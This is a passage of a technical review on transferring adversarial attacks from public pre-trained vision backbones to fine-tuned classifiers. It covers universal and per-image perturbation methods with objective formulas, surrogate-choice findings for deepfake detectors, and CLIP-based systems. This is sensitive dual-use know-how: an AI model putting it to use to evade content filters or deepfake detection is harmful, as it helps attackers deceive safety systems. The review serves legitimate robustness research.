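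The choice of source network also affects robustness. Averaged over the seven datasets, accuracy under attack rose from 16.7% with ResNet-18 to 29.6% with WideResNet-101-2, whose weight file is eleven times as large. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small network relies more on non-robust features when its source task is hard. To test this, they pre-trained one network on 50,000 pictures from ten ImageNet animal classes and another on 50,000 from CIFAR-10, which they consider easier. After fine-tuning on pets, the network pre-trained on ImageNet animals had higher clean accuracy (75.9% against 62.9%) but lower accuracy under attack (17.0% against 26.5%). Both were less accurate under attack than the main comparison's network trained on pets from scratch, which reached 40.2%. The two source datasets also differ in resolution and content, so the result is consistent with the explanation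 but doesn't confirm it.

### How large the difference is

The paper gives no unit for its limit of 0.5, but it must mean half a brightness level, or 0.5/255. If colour values ran from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 would let the attacker turn every picture the same shade of grey, and no classifier could then be right 57% of the time. An attacker who uploads ordinary image files would have to change pixels by at least one whole level.

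At a limit of two levels, PGD reduced the accuracy of every fine-tuned network to 0.24% or less. Most networks trained from scratch did not do much better, with 5.5% on pets, 3.9% on NICO, 6.9% on cars, 0.6% on food and 1.1% on CIFAR-10. Training from scratch still had a large advantage only on flowers, at 39.3%, and the letters, at 95.7%.

Even at a limit of half a level, PGD probably made the networks trained from scratch look stronger than they were. Zhang and colleagues also tried a single-step attack and AutoAttack, a set of varied attacks designed to measure robustness more reliably. The table shows percentage accuracy under each attack at the same limit.

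| Target dataset | Scratch: one step | Scratch: AutoAttack | Fine-tuned: one step | Fine-tuned: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 38.18 | 5.61 | 26.25 | 1.04 |
| NICO | 51.88 | 13.06 | 39.02 | 5.57 |
| Flowers | 55.20 | 3.48 | 39.00 | 11.35 |
| Cars | 52.20 | 3.46 | 25.06 | 2.46 |
| Food | 28.86 | 2.45 | 12.19 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.10 | 18.61 | 24.52 | 0.41 |
| Alphabet | 99.87 | 99.69 | 75.83 | 0.00 |

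On the networks trained from scratch, PGD did slightly less damage than the single-step attack on five of the seven datasets. On the fine-tuned networks, this happened only with food. PGD should do at least as much damage as one large step, because it takes ten small steps and can correct its direction along the way. It evidently missed many weaknesses of the networks trained from scratch, since AutoAttack found many more. On pets, for example, their accuracy was 40.2% under PGD and 5.6% under AutoAttack.

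AutoAttack therefore shrinks most of the differences. Excluding the letters, the networks trained from scratch averaged 48.1% accuracy under PGD, and the fine-tuned ones averaged 19.0%. Under AutoAttack, the averages were 7.8% and 3.5%. On flowers, the fine-tuned network did better under AutoAttack, with 11.4% against 3.5%. Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuned networks did worse by every criterion, but their figures show otherwise for flowers under AutoAttack and for food under the one-step attack at two levels.

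Pre-training still made classifiers much less robust to attack on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet. On the other five datasets, training from scratch to avoid ImageNet's weaknesses would lower clean accuracy, and the classifier would still misclassify most attacked pictures.

The universal-perturbation test does not have this problem, because the team computed the perturbation on the ImageNet network and added the same pattern to every picture. It shows that fine-tuned networks inherit specific weaknesses, even if networks trained from scratch have just as many of their own. Inherited weaknesses are more useful to an attacker without access to the fine-tuned model, because they can look for them in the public weights.

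### When pre-training helps

Pre-training can also make a classifier harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2019 Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika got more robust classifiers by using adversarial training during both pre-training and fine-tuning than by using it without pre-training. This is compatible with the results for ordinary ImageNet weights, because adversarial training discourages a network from relying on features that an attacker can flip, so the pre-trained weights should contain fewer of them.

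Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave 66.1% accuracy under PGD when it started from adversarially trained ImageNet weights and 1.3% when it started from ordinary ones, while training from scratch gave 57.3%. On cars, though, the network trained from scratch did better, with 53.6% against 45.5% for the one that started from adversarially trained weights. These figures come from PGD alone, so some may be too high.

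Starting from ordinary weights and using adversarial training only during fine-tuning gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD to 74.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 80.7%. On pets, clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 40.3%, well below the 60.6% from training from scratch, so the developer lost the main benefit of pre-training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) describe the transfer in such cases as suboptimal and propose changing the attack limit on a schedule during fine-tuning. They note that public repositories contain many ordinary pre-trained models, but that the potential of these models for robust fine-tuning is less well understood.

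## How well do attacks built from public weights work on fine-tuned models?

An attacker who has only the public weights can often make a fine-tuned classifier fail on most pictures if they can change each colour value by ten or so brightness levels. But in published tests, some attacks barely raise the error rate, while others leave the classifier no better than guessing. Much of the difference comes from how the backbone learned its features and which of its layers the attacker targets. How much of the backbone the developer allowed to change during fine-tuning also matters.

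### What the attacker has

The usual threat model is gray-box, meaning the attacker has the public backbone but not the adapted model. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes attacks that work on any new task, survive fine-tuning and are invisible to people. An attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer.

Studies also differ in whether the attacker has the target image in advance. An attacker trying to get a banned photograph past a content filter can compute a perturbation for that photograph, but one tampering with a live camera feed needs a universal perturbation prepared beforehand. Some studies also let the attacker submit many images to the fine-tuned classifier and keep the ones that fool it.

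The main studies limit attacks to changing each pixel by ten to 13 brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues found that changes of only two levels reduced fine-tuned networks to almost zero accuracy when the attacker had full access to them, so it is unsurprising that classifiers can fail at ten. It is less clear how often they fail when the attacker knows only the starting weights.

### Early attacks on frozen backbones

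If the developer freezes the backbone, any two pictures with the same features in the public network will get the same answer from the finished classifier, whatever the new head has learned. In 2018, Bolun Wang and colleagues used this to attack classifiers by changing a picture until its features matched those of a picture from the class they wanted. This attack requires at least one picture of that class.

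Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, removed this requirement. They had in mind systems that use faces to verify identity, where an attacker with a photograph of an authorised person could simply present the photograph. Their main example starts from VGG-Face, a public network trained to recognise 2,622 people, which reduces each picture to 4,096 features. The attack creates an image that gives one feature a huge value and keeps the others near zero. The score for person $c$ is then roughly the head's weight for that feature times the feature's value:

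$$s_c \approx W_{c,i}\,x_i$$

Suppose the head gives this feature a weight of 0.02 for one person and 0.01 for another. If the feature's value is 1, the two scores differ by only 0.01, and the classifier gives the two people nearly equal probabilities. If the attack succeeds in raising the value to 1,000, the scores differ by 10. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then makes the first person about 22,000 times as likely as the second, a confidence of over 99.99%.

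To create the image, the attacker starts with a blank picture and adjusts its pixels to minimise

$$\gamma\,(F(x)_i - 1000)^2 + \beta \sum_{l \ne i} \max(0,\,F(x)_l)^2$$

Here $F(x)$ is the list of features, $\gamma$ is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.01. The second term leaves out negative values because the network sets them to zero.

The attacker doesn't know which person each feature is linked to, so they submit one image after another. Rezaei and Liu trained new heads to recognise between 5 and 20 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They report that a few attempts are enough to make the model identify an image as one of these people, and that getting every person at least once takes far fewer than 4,096 attempts.

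These images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they can differ from a natural picture by any amount. They also produce an unusual pattern of features, since a real face activates several features at once. According to *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey, a more sophisticated classifier that accounts for the distribution of the features can resist the attack.

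*Headless Horseman* returned to small changes. The attacker runs a picture through the complete ImageNet network, including its original head, to see how it ranks the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attacker then uses PGD to push the picture towards one of the high-ranking classes. The picture doesn't have to show anything from ImageNet, because the attacker only aims to disturb features that the new head probably uses too.

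The attack targeted a frozen ImageNet backbone with a new head for CIFAR-10. At a limit of 8/255, it raised the model's error rate from 22.1% to 66.2%. This is a modest result for an attacker who has an exact copy of the backbone. Random noise of the same magnitude, which requires no knowledge of the weights, raised the error rate to 44.4%, about half the increase that the attack caused.

The same paper also showed that an attacker doesn't need the surrogate's classification head. In its test with two separately trained CIFAR-10 networks, a second attack used the distance between an image's features and the average features of each class instead of the surrogate's class scores. With perturbations of up to 8/255, this worked about as well as ordinary PGD. Later attacks mostly targeted the features directly.

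### One perturbation for every task

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked networks after the whole backbone had changed. They computed a single universal perturbation on the public weights, using only ImageNet pictures, and added it to the test pictures of ten new tasks. The tasks included recognising cars, pets, food, textures, aircraft, birds and house numbers. The basic version of the attack (PAP) looks for the perturbation that most increases the activity of the first layer:

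$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert f^{1}(x+\delta)\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.05$$

Here $f^1$ is the output of the first layer, and the average is over ImageNet pictures. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.05 allows a change of nearly 13 of the usual 256 brightness levels. The objective doesn't depend on any class, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the new classifier is for.

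Ban and Dong chose the first layer because early layers usually change least during fine-tuning, which they confirmed on three networks. If a perturbation makes these layers respond strongly everywhere, the useful signals get lost. In one example, a network fine-tuned on cars responded to tyres and lamps in a clean picture, but the perturbation raised activity across the whole picture and hid those responses.

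The best version of the attack also computes the perturbation on random noise with varying brightness and contrast, because new datasets can differ from ImageNet in both. The table shows the average error rate over the ten tasks. SimCLRv2 and MAE pre-train models without labels. SimCLRv2 trains a model to match altered copies of the same picture, and MAE trains a model to fill in missing parts of a picture.

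| Pre-trained network | No perturbation | Best older method | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 12.7% | 59.3% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 13.6% | 69.3% | 77.80% |
| Vision Transformer, MAE | 12.3% | 77.7% | 95.30% |

The paper's attack success rate, in the last column, includes pictures that the classifiers would have got wrong anyway. The perturbation itself added about 59, 64 and 83 percentage points to the error rate. Its pattern matters, because brightening every pixel by 0.05 left the average error at about 13%. The attack made the Vision Transformer about as inaccurate as a classifier that gives the same answer for every picture, which would be wrong about 95% of the time on these tasks.

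The averages hide large differences between tasks. With the ResNet-101, the error rate was only 11.4% on one task and 14.6% on another, which the paper lists as house numbers and CIFAR-10. An older universal attack reached 61.7% on the second task. The averages are more reliable than the figures for single tasks, because some of the paper's columns seem to be mixed up. Two of its tables assign the same ResNet-50 results to different datasets. It also reports a 99.4% error rate for the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, where giving the same answer for every image would be wrong only 90% of the time.

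A real attacker may also get slightly lower rates than these. Ban and Dong saved each perturbation at four stages of its computation and reported the best result, but an attacker without access to the target could not tell which stage was best. Ban and Dong also ran each experiment only once.

The attack's average success rate on two other backbones was 59.7% for a ResNet-50 pre-trained with MoCo and 93.6% for one from CLIP. But the CLIP network was fragile in general, since an older attack that doesn't account for fine-tuning reached 89.1% on it.

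### Why a weaker attack on ImageNet can transfer better

An attack that works well on the public network may work badly after fine-tuning. One older universal attack looks for the shortest way to push each picture into a different ImageNet class. On the ResNet-101, it produced an error rate of 88.1% on ImageNet but only 43.9% on the fine-tuned tasks. The basic first-layer attack produced 37.4% on ImageNet and 66.9% on the fine-tuned tasks. An attacker who chose between them by their results on the public network would have picked the one that worked worse after fine-tuning.

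Ban and Dong explain the difference by how consistent the attack's direction is. Each picture leads to a slightly different change to the perturbation, and they measured how similar these changes were. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity for the ResNet-101 was 0.61 with the first-layer attack and 0.002 with the older one. If ImageNet pictures all move the perturbation in nearly the same direction, pictures from a new dataset probably will too.

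This explanation works less well for the Vision Transformer. The first-layer attack had a similarity of 0.14 and an average error rate of 94.0% on the new tasks. Another attack had almost the same similarity, 0.13, but its average error rate was 53.4%. Some other property of the first-layer attack must matter as well.

Longer fine-tuning didn't remove the weakness. On STL-10, a small set of photographs in ten classes, one network classified 95.4% of clean pictures and 55.0% of perturbed ones correctly after five epochs. By epoch 19, its accuracy had risen to 97.0% on clean pictures but fallen to 29.0% on perturbed ones. A developer who stops training when clean accuracy peaks may therefore end up with a more vulnerable classifier than one who stops earlier.

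AdvEncoder (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) also makes universal perturbations for unknown tasks. It trains a second network, called a generator, to produce them. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvEncoder's three training goals as disrupting the backbone's output, changing the picture's fine detail and keeping the change hard to see.

### A separate perturbation for each picture

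Zheng and colleagues gave the attacker the picture as well as the public weights. Their method, DTA, computes a new perturbation for each picture and is designed for Vision Transformers. These networks divide a picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. A typical model uses 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, including one that summarises the whole picture. DTA tries to make the tokens for the altered picture $x'$ as different as possible from those for the original $x$. It does this by minimising their average similarity at layer $k$:

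$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \cos\big(f^{k}(x)_t,\ f^{k}(x')_t\big)$$

The cosine between two tokens is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Zheng and colleagues found that the lower the average cosine was on the public network, the more often the attack succeeded on the fine-tuned one. An attacker can therefore estimate the chances of success without access to the target.

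DTA uses the same measure to choose layers. It starts by attacking the first layer with three large steps and stops if the similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise, it attacks the middle and late layers together, finds the four whose tokens changed most, and restarts the attack on those four.

The team tested DTA at a limit of 10/255 on ten datasets and three backbones, pre-trained with MAE, DINO and AugReg. Of these, AugReg trains on labelled ImageNet pictures. On fully fine-tuned models, DTA raised the average error rate from about 14% on clean pictures to 93.1%. NRDM, an older attack that also disturbs features separately for each picture, averaged 82.5%. The team tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best results, so a real attacker might do somewhat worse.

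The study also found that attacking the first layer works much less well on some backbones than on others. When the team tested PAP on the fully fine-tuned networks, the average error was 94.7% for MAE but only 34.4% for AugReg and 23.0% for DINO. The token similarities suggest that this is because each backbone is most vulnerable at a different depth: layers 1 to 3 of 12 for MAE, 7 to 9 for DINO, and 11 and 12 for AugReg. In a separate test of success rates, however, attacking the middle layers worked better for both DINO and AugReg. The evidence that the first layer is the wrong target for these two backbones is therefore more consistent than the evidence that the deepest layers are vulnerable.

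Zheng and colleagues suggest that MAE depends on its early layers because it has to rebuild missing parts of the image step by step. DINO and AugReg rely more on grouping images by their deeper features. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because SimCLRv2 also learns by comparing whole images, and PAP still caused error rates of 72% to 78% on its ResNets. The architecture may matter too. The first layer's weights may change least during fine-tuning, but an attack on that layer is only useful if the disturbance spreads through the rest of the network.

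Larger models were harder to attack. On four datasets, DTA averaged 93.1% against a small AugReg model and 75.3% against a large one. PAP averaged 4.8% against the large model, so it probably had almost no effect.

These attacks can also affect systems that do more than classify. DTA reduced an object detector's score from 51.5 to 35.6, and reduced the score of a system that labels every pixel from 48.1 to 15.5. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports that an attack on the internal structure of transformers also disrupts captioning, image search and depth estimation.

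### How much the tuning method matters

Freezing more of the backbone should help the attacker, because the fine-tuned classifier stays closer to the public weights. Zheng and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable layers alongside the frozen ones. The table shows average error rates over the same ten datasets.

| Attack and backbone | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
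|---|---|---|---|
| DTA on MAE | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| DTA on AugReg | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| DTA on DINO | 88.1% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| PAP on MAE | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| PAP on AugReg | 34.4% | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| PAP on DINO | 23.0% | 48.7% | 56.7% |

The paper concludes that parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves models more vulnerable. For DTA, the evidence comes almost entirely from DINO, and mainly from two of its tasks. On house numbers, for example, the error rate was 37.1% after full fine-tuning, 78.0% with LoRA and 90.3% with AdaptFormer. On the other two backbones, DTA already did nearly as much damage as possible, so the tuning method could make little difference.

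The PAP results on AugReg and DINO are clearer because they are far from this ceiling. Slightly higher error rates on clean pictures explain less than half of the increase. On DINO, PAP added about 11 points to the clean error rate after full fine-tuning, 36 with LoRA and 41 with AdaptFormer. Full fine-tuning therefore gives some protection against a weak attack but much less against a strong one.

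Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied the effect of tuning on a larger scale. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public backbones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and datasets of pet and flower images. They tuned each combination of backbone and dataset in four ways, training either the whole network or only the new layers, with either one new layer or three. They then attacked each classifier using others built on the same backbone, making about 20,000 comparisons in total.

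In this setup, the most useful detail for an attacker to know was whether the developer had trained the whole network or only the new layers. The target dataset was the next most useful, and the number of new layers was the least. Attacks built from these surrogates easily fooled classifiers with a frozen backbone, succeeding almost as often as attacks with full access. They were much less effective when the developer had trained every weight.

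Arakelyan and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that needs no surrogate classifier. It uses PGD on the public backbone to make the altered picture's features as different as possible from the original's. This "backbone attack" worked better than attacks using almost any of the surrogate classifiers and, according to the paper, remained effective for every tuning method. Using a badly matched surrogate can apparently work less well than using none, because its head and fine-tuning introduce details that the target does not share.

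The paper also says that the backbone attack beats a strong black-box attack and comes close to a white-box one, but it shows these comparisons only in charts, without stating the values. The black-box comparison is also limited because the team allowed only ten queries per picture. They used the Square attack, which makes random changes and checks how the target responds. According to the paper's review of earlier work, black-box attacks often need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. The result therefore shows that public weights help an attacker more than ten queries do, but an attacker with unlimited queries might do much better without the weights.

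The paper gives an average transfer rate for each backbone, and the mean across the 21 families is about 63% on CIFAR-10, 80% on CIFAR-100, 47% on pets and 29% on flowers. These rates include errors that the classifiers made without any attack, which probably explains some of the highest figures. For example, backbones pre-trained to colour black-and-white photographs had rates of 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10, which is about the error rate of random guessing.

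On pets, the backbone attack's rate of 47% is far below the 95% or more that DTA achieved. The choice of layers is a plausible reason, because the backbone attack targets the final features, which full fine-tuning tends to change most, while DTA searches for the most vulnerable layers. The studies also used different networks and attacks, which could also explain the gap.

None of these studies compares its fine-tuned targets with similar classifiers that started from different weights. The success rates therefore show how often attacks succeed when the attacker has the target's starting weights, but not how much that success depends on having them.

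### Choosing the wrong answer

Most of these attacks succeed if the classifier makes any mistake. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, tried to control which mistake it makes. The attacker chooses a "threat image", such as a picture of a cat, and trains a generator to alter other pictures so that the backbone gives them the same features as the threat image. The classifier should then give the altered pictures the same answer as the threat image, so the attacker needn't know the new task's classes.

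This attack works on the same principle as the 2018 attack by Bolun Wang and colleagues, but its generator can alter new pictures without a separate search for each one. Lei and colleagues tested it on ten small ResNet-18 backbones, all pre-trained on CIFAR-10 without fixed class heads. They varied the pictures used to train the generator and the dataset of the new task. The average share of altered pictures that got the chosen answer ranged from 60.8% to 100%.

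The lowest average success rate came from training the generator on CIFAR-10 and attacking a classifier of animal photographs. Even there, the rates for individual backbones ranged from 21.2% to 98.3%. The success rate also counts pictures that the classifier would have assigned to the chosen class without the attack, which make up about a tenth of all pictures in a balanced ten-class task.

The method's formula describes a new head on an unchanged backbone. If fine-tuning also changes the backbone, two images whose features match in the public model may no longer match in the fine-tuned one. An untargeted attack can still succeed, because almost any large disturbance to the features is enough. A targeted attack has to move the features to a particular place, so full fine-tuning should hinder it more.

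### Patterns that people can see

An attacker usually needs control over the image file to use a faint perturbation, because a camera would blur or lose much of it. A visible pattern can work when placed in front of the camera. In 2017, Brown and colleagues designed a printable sticker that made ImageNet classifiers label a scene as a toaster. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI put a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. These attacks exploit what the networks have learned about toasters and written words, but both demonstrations used the pre-trained models, not fine-tuned versions of them.

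Salman and colleagues showed with tennis-ball and chain-link overlays that visible patterns also have some effect on fine-tuned classifiers. But they didn't optimise the patterns to fool a classifier or measure how often the patterns caused errors. An attacker could see that a pattern affects the public network, but a fine-tuned classifier of birds or aircraft has no "tennis ball" class, so they would have to guess which new class the pattern favours or submit test pictures to find out.

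The images that Rezaei and Liu created also have no limit on how visible they can be, and each one targets a single learned feature, but they kept the backbone frozen when they trained the new classifiers. None of these studies tested a patch designed on public weights against a fully fine-tuned classifier. The high success rates for faint perturbations don't reliably predict how well such a patch would work, because a patch that imitates a whole object depends heavily on later layers, which usually change more during fine-tuning than the early layers that PAP targets.

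## Is it shared weights, shared data or shared architecture that lets attacks transfer?

A fine-tuned classifier and the public network it came from share an architecture, the weights that fine-tuning started from, and features learned from the source dataset. Any of the three could explain why an attack made on the public network also fools the fine-tuned one. Experiments that vary them separately suggest that attacks transfer best when two networks share all three. But attacks also transfer between networks that share no weights, especially if their pre-training was similar.

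### Sixty deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector is a classifier with two classes, real and manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pre-training (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of fine-tuning data. Four of the fine-tuning sets each contained one type of fake (swapped faces, faces with someone else's expressions, edited faces or wholly generated faces), and the fifth contained all four types. Every weight could change during fine-tuning.

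For each of 60 detectors, the researchers altered 2,000 manipulated pictures to make that detector classify them as real, limiting the changes to 8/255. They then tested the altered pictures on the other 59 detectors, which gives 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target. The success rate counts only pictures that the target had recognised as fake before the attack.

All of these experiments used two attacks, CW-EOT and a version of AutoAttack. CW-EOT searches for a change that still works after the picture is slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled, or has noise added, and that fools the surrogate by a clear margin.

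Mamede and colleagues compared matched pairs of surrogate and target models, because pairs that share an architecture may also differ from the rest in other ways, which would make a simple average misleading. Suppose the surrogate is a ResNet-34 fine-tuned on swapped faces and the target is a Vision Transformer fine-tuned on edited faces. Each has one version pre-trained on ImageNet and one pre-trained on face recognition, which makes four pairs. Two of these pairs share their pre-training and two do not, and the rest of the design is the same. The difference in average success between the two groups is one estimate of the effect of shared pre-training, and the researchers averaged 870 such differences. They did the same for the other characteristics. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the success rate, with 95% confidence intervals.

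| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pre-training | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Fine-tuning data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Only the broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

All four characteristics helped both attacks transfer. An exact match in architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pre-training and fine-tuning data mattered most for CW-EOT, though the intervals for those two overlap so much that it is unclear which matters more. Mamede and colleagues suggest that two networks can be similar in several ways and that each attack exploits a different kind of similarity, but they did not measure this inside the networks.

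### Separating the weights from everything else

No row in the table measures the effect of shared weights. Two detectors start from the same weights only if they share both architecture and pre-training. The paper charts the success rate for each pair of detectors but gives no average for such pairs. The averages it does give still narrow the possible answers.

In 750 of the 870 comparisons of pre-training, the surrogate and the target have different architectures and so cannot share any weights. Even if shared pre-training had raised CW-EOT's success by the full 100 points in each of the other 120, the average effect across the 750 would have to be almost 9 points to produce the overall average of 21.25. At least part of the effect must therefore come from something other than shared weights.

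For AutoAttack, the combination of architecture and pre-training seems to matter more than either one alone. When the two detectors had different pre-training, the attack succeeded on only 2% to 3% of pictures on average. Of the 1,800 such pairs, 300 share an architecture. Even if those 300 produced every success, their average success rate would be at most 18%, so a shared architecture without shared pre-training can have added at most 18 points. The overall effect of architecture is 22.34 points, averaged over 50 comparisons with different pre-training and 40 with the same. To reach that figure, a shared architecture must have added an average of at least 28 points in the 40 comparisons where the detectors also started from the same weights.

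This still doesn't prove that the weights are responsible. Two copies of one architecture, trained separately on ImageNet from different random weights, might share just as many weaknesses. *Headless Horseman*'s attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 transferred very well between two separately trained networks of the same design. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not compare such copies.

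"Shared pre-training" also combines several factors. ImageNet and face-recognition pre-training use different pictures and different tasks, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. The two groups of detectors also used different colour scaling for most architectures, and often different fine-tuning settings. The test of fine-tuning data varied only the fakes, because all 60 detectors learned from the same real faces.

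Many of the detectors were also mediocre. On a mixture of all four types of fake, their average AUC was 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. The effects might be larger or smaller in accurate classifiers.

### A poor average and a strong best case

Averaged over all surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded on 7.21% of pictures and CW-EOT on 19.52%. The average rose to 64.48% when a picture counted as a success if either attack, using any surrogate from a restricted set, produced a version that fooled the target. The set excluded every surrogate with the target's architecture and every surrogate whose fine-tuning data included all of the target's fakes.

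The rate rises so much partly because the attacker gets many attempts. A detector fine-tuned on one type of fake still has 30 eligible surrogates, and using two attacks with each gives 60 altered versions of each picture. If each version had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would work for about 70% of pictures. Real attempts are not independent, since some pictures are easier to disguise than others, but different surrogates evidently succeed on different pictures.

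The restrictions still allow surrogates with the same pre-training as the target, and half of the eligible surrogates have it, so the 64.48% is not a success rate between unrelated networks. The restrictions reduced AutoAttack's success rate much more than CW-EOT's. Using the best version of each picture, AutoAttack's rate fell from 91.90% with all 59 surrogates to 29.71% with the restricted set, while CW-EOT's fell from 90.01% to 62.59%.

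An attacker can get such rates in practice only by finding out which version works. Someone posting fake pictures on a site that visibly blocks them could keep trying, unless the site limits the number of uploads. An attacker with only one attempt would do much worse, though still better than average if they picked a surrogate with the right pre-training.

### Starting from the same weights

In an older experiment, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) compared networks with and without shared starting weights more directly. For *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, they made adversarial examples on one small network, the surrogate, and tried them on a target network with the same architecture but trained on a different dataset. They trained the target from random weights, from the surrogate's weights, or from the weights of a third network that the surrogate had also started from.

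In one test, the surrogate was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and the targets were each trained on 74 pictures of digits from USPS, a postal collection. The single-step attack could change each pixel by about 16 brightness levels. Under attack, accuracy stayed above 80% for the target trained from random weights. It was 70.59% for the target descended from the same house-number network as the surrogate, and 17.53% for the target fine-tuned from the surrogate itself.

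The surrogate's examples did even more damage to that last network than examples made on the network itself. This is probably due more to the single-step attack than to the network. Fine-tuning on only 74 pictures may also have changed the weights very little, which would make this an unusually easy case for transfer.

Starting from the same weights did not always help attacks transfer. In one test, the surrogate and the target both started from MNIST weights, but the surrogate was then trained on house numbers and the target on computer-generated digits. Adversarial examples transferred less well between them, relative to a direct attack, than between networks trained separately. Zhang, Song and colleagues suggest that handwritten digits were too unlike either of the new datasets. In another test, they compared two source datasets of equal size, fine-tuning on 600 MNIST pictures each time.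 Examples made on the source network transferred better when it had been trained on USPS, whose handwritten digits resemble MNIST's, than when it had been trained on house numbers.

These results show that inheriting weights makes attacks transfer better even when the architecture stays the same. They agree with Zhang, Sang and colleagues' test of a universal perturbation made on an ImageNet network. But inherited weights also carry what the surrogate learned from its data. Neither study included a target that started from a separate network trained on the same source data with different random initial weights, which would show how much of the effect comes from the data alone.

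The two studies' results on direct attacks conflict, however. Zhang, Song and colleagues found that fine-tuning made networks harder to attack. On MNIST, a network pre-trained on house numbers and then fine-tuned had 84.96% accuracy under a direct attack, compared with 50.86% for a network trained from scratch. But they used only the single-step attack and small target datasets, and their source and target tasks were closely related, so the result is weak evidence against the finding that ImageNet weights make classifiers easier to attack.

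### Architecture against pre-training

CLIP is a useful comparison because many systems use it and some of its architectures also exist in versions trained on ImageNet. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, attacked more than 20 systems that use CLIP to outline or find objects, write captions or answer questions about pictures. Like DTA, their attack turns the features of each patch away from the originals, but it does so at every layer of the surrogate at once. They limited the perturbation to 8/255.

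Most of these systems are not ordinary classifiers, but segmentation systems come close because they assign a class to every pixel. The researchers attacked several of them using two surrogate architectures, ViT-B (a Vision Transformer) and ConvNeXt-L (a large convolutional network). They used two versions of each surrogate, one trained on captioned pictures, as CLIP is, and the other on ImageNet's labels. The table shows the average overlap, in percent, between the regions a system marked and the correct ones, so a lower score means a more successful attack.

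| Surrogate | FC-CLIP (ConvNeXt-L) | SED (ConvNeXt-L) | CAT-Seg (ViT-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.22 | 49.57 | 46.17 |
| Same architecture, trained on captions | 0.62 | 5.65 | 4.23 |
| Different architecture, trained on captions | 34.39 | 22.49 | 23.34 |
| Same architecture, trained on ImageNet | 40.40 | 29.32 | 24.44 |
| Different architecture, trained on ImageNet | 52.37 | 35.46 | 35.71 |

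Attacks built on a surrogate that matched the target in both kind of pre-training and architecture destroyed nearly all of the target's performance. When only one matched, sharing the kind of pre-training did slightly more damage than sharing the architecture for all three systems, though the difference for CAT-Seg was only about one point. The caption-trained ConvNeXt-L remained an effective surrogate after fine-tuning on ImageNet, with FC-CLIP still scoring only 1.56 under attack. Training on ImageNet's labels is therefore not enough to make a network a poor surrogate, and what the network learned before that training matters.

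Hu and colleagues recorded whether the architectures matched, but not whether a system had started from the same weight file as the surrogate. Several groups have published their own versions of CLIP, so the row with the lowest scores may mix identical weights with separately trained ones. The team also attacked only systems built on CLIP. Caption-trained surrogates might be better for attacking any system. Testing systems built from ImageNet weights would have shown whether the order reverses.

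Matching the surrogate's architecture to the target's did not always produce the strongest attack, either. ZSSeg and ZegFormer, two other segmentation systems, both use ViT-B, yet the ConvNeXt-L surrogate reduced their scores slightly more than the ViT-B one did. LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, uses a larger transformer than either surrogate, but its accuracy still fell from 54.1% to 37.6% on pictures altered using the ViT-B surrogate.

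Networks trained in a similar way can also share weaknesses without sharing any weights. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that different ordinary classifiers were sensitive to almost entirely different parts of a picture. Adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar parts even when their architectures differed, and attacks transferred better among them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that attacks made using adversarially trained surrogates transfer better, both within a type of architecture and between types.

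### Networks with no classes in common

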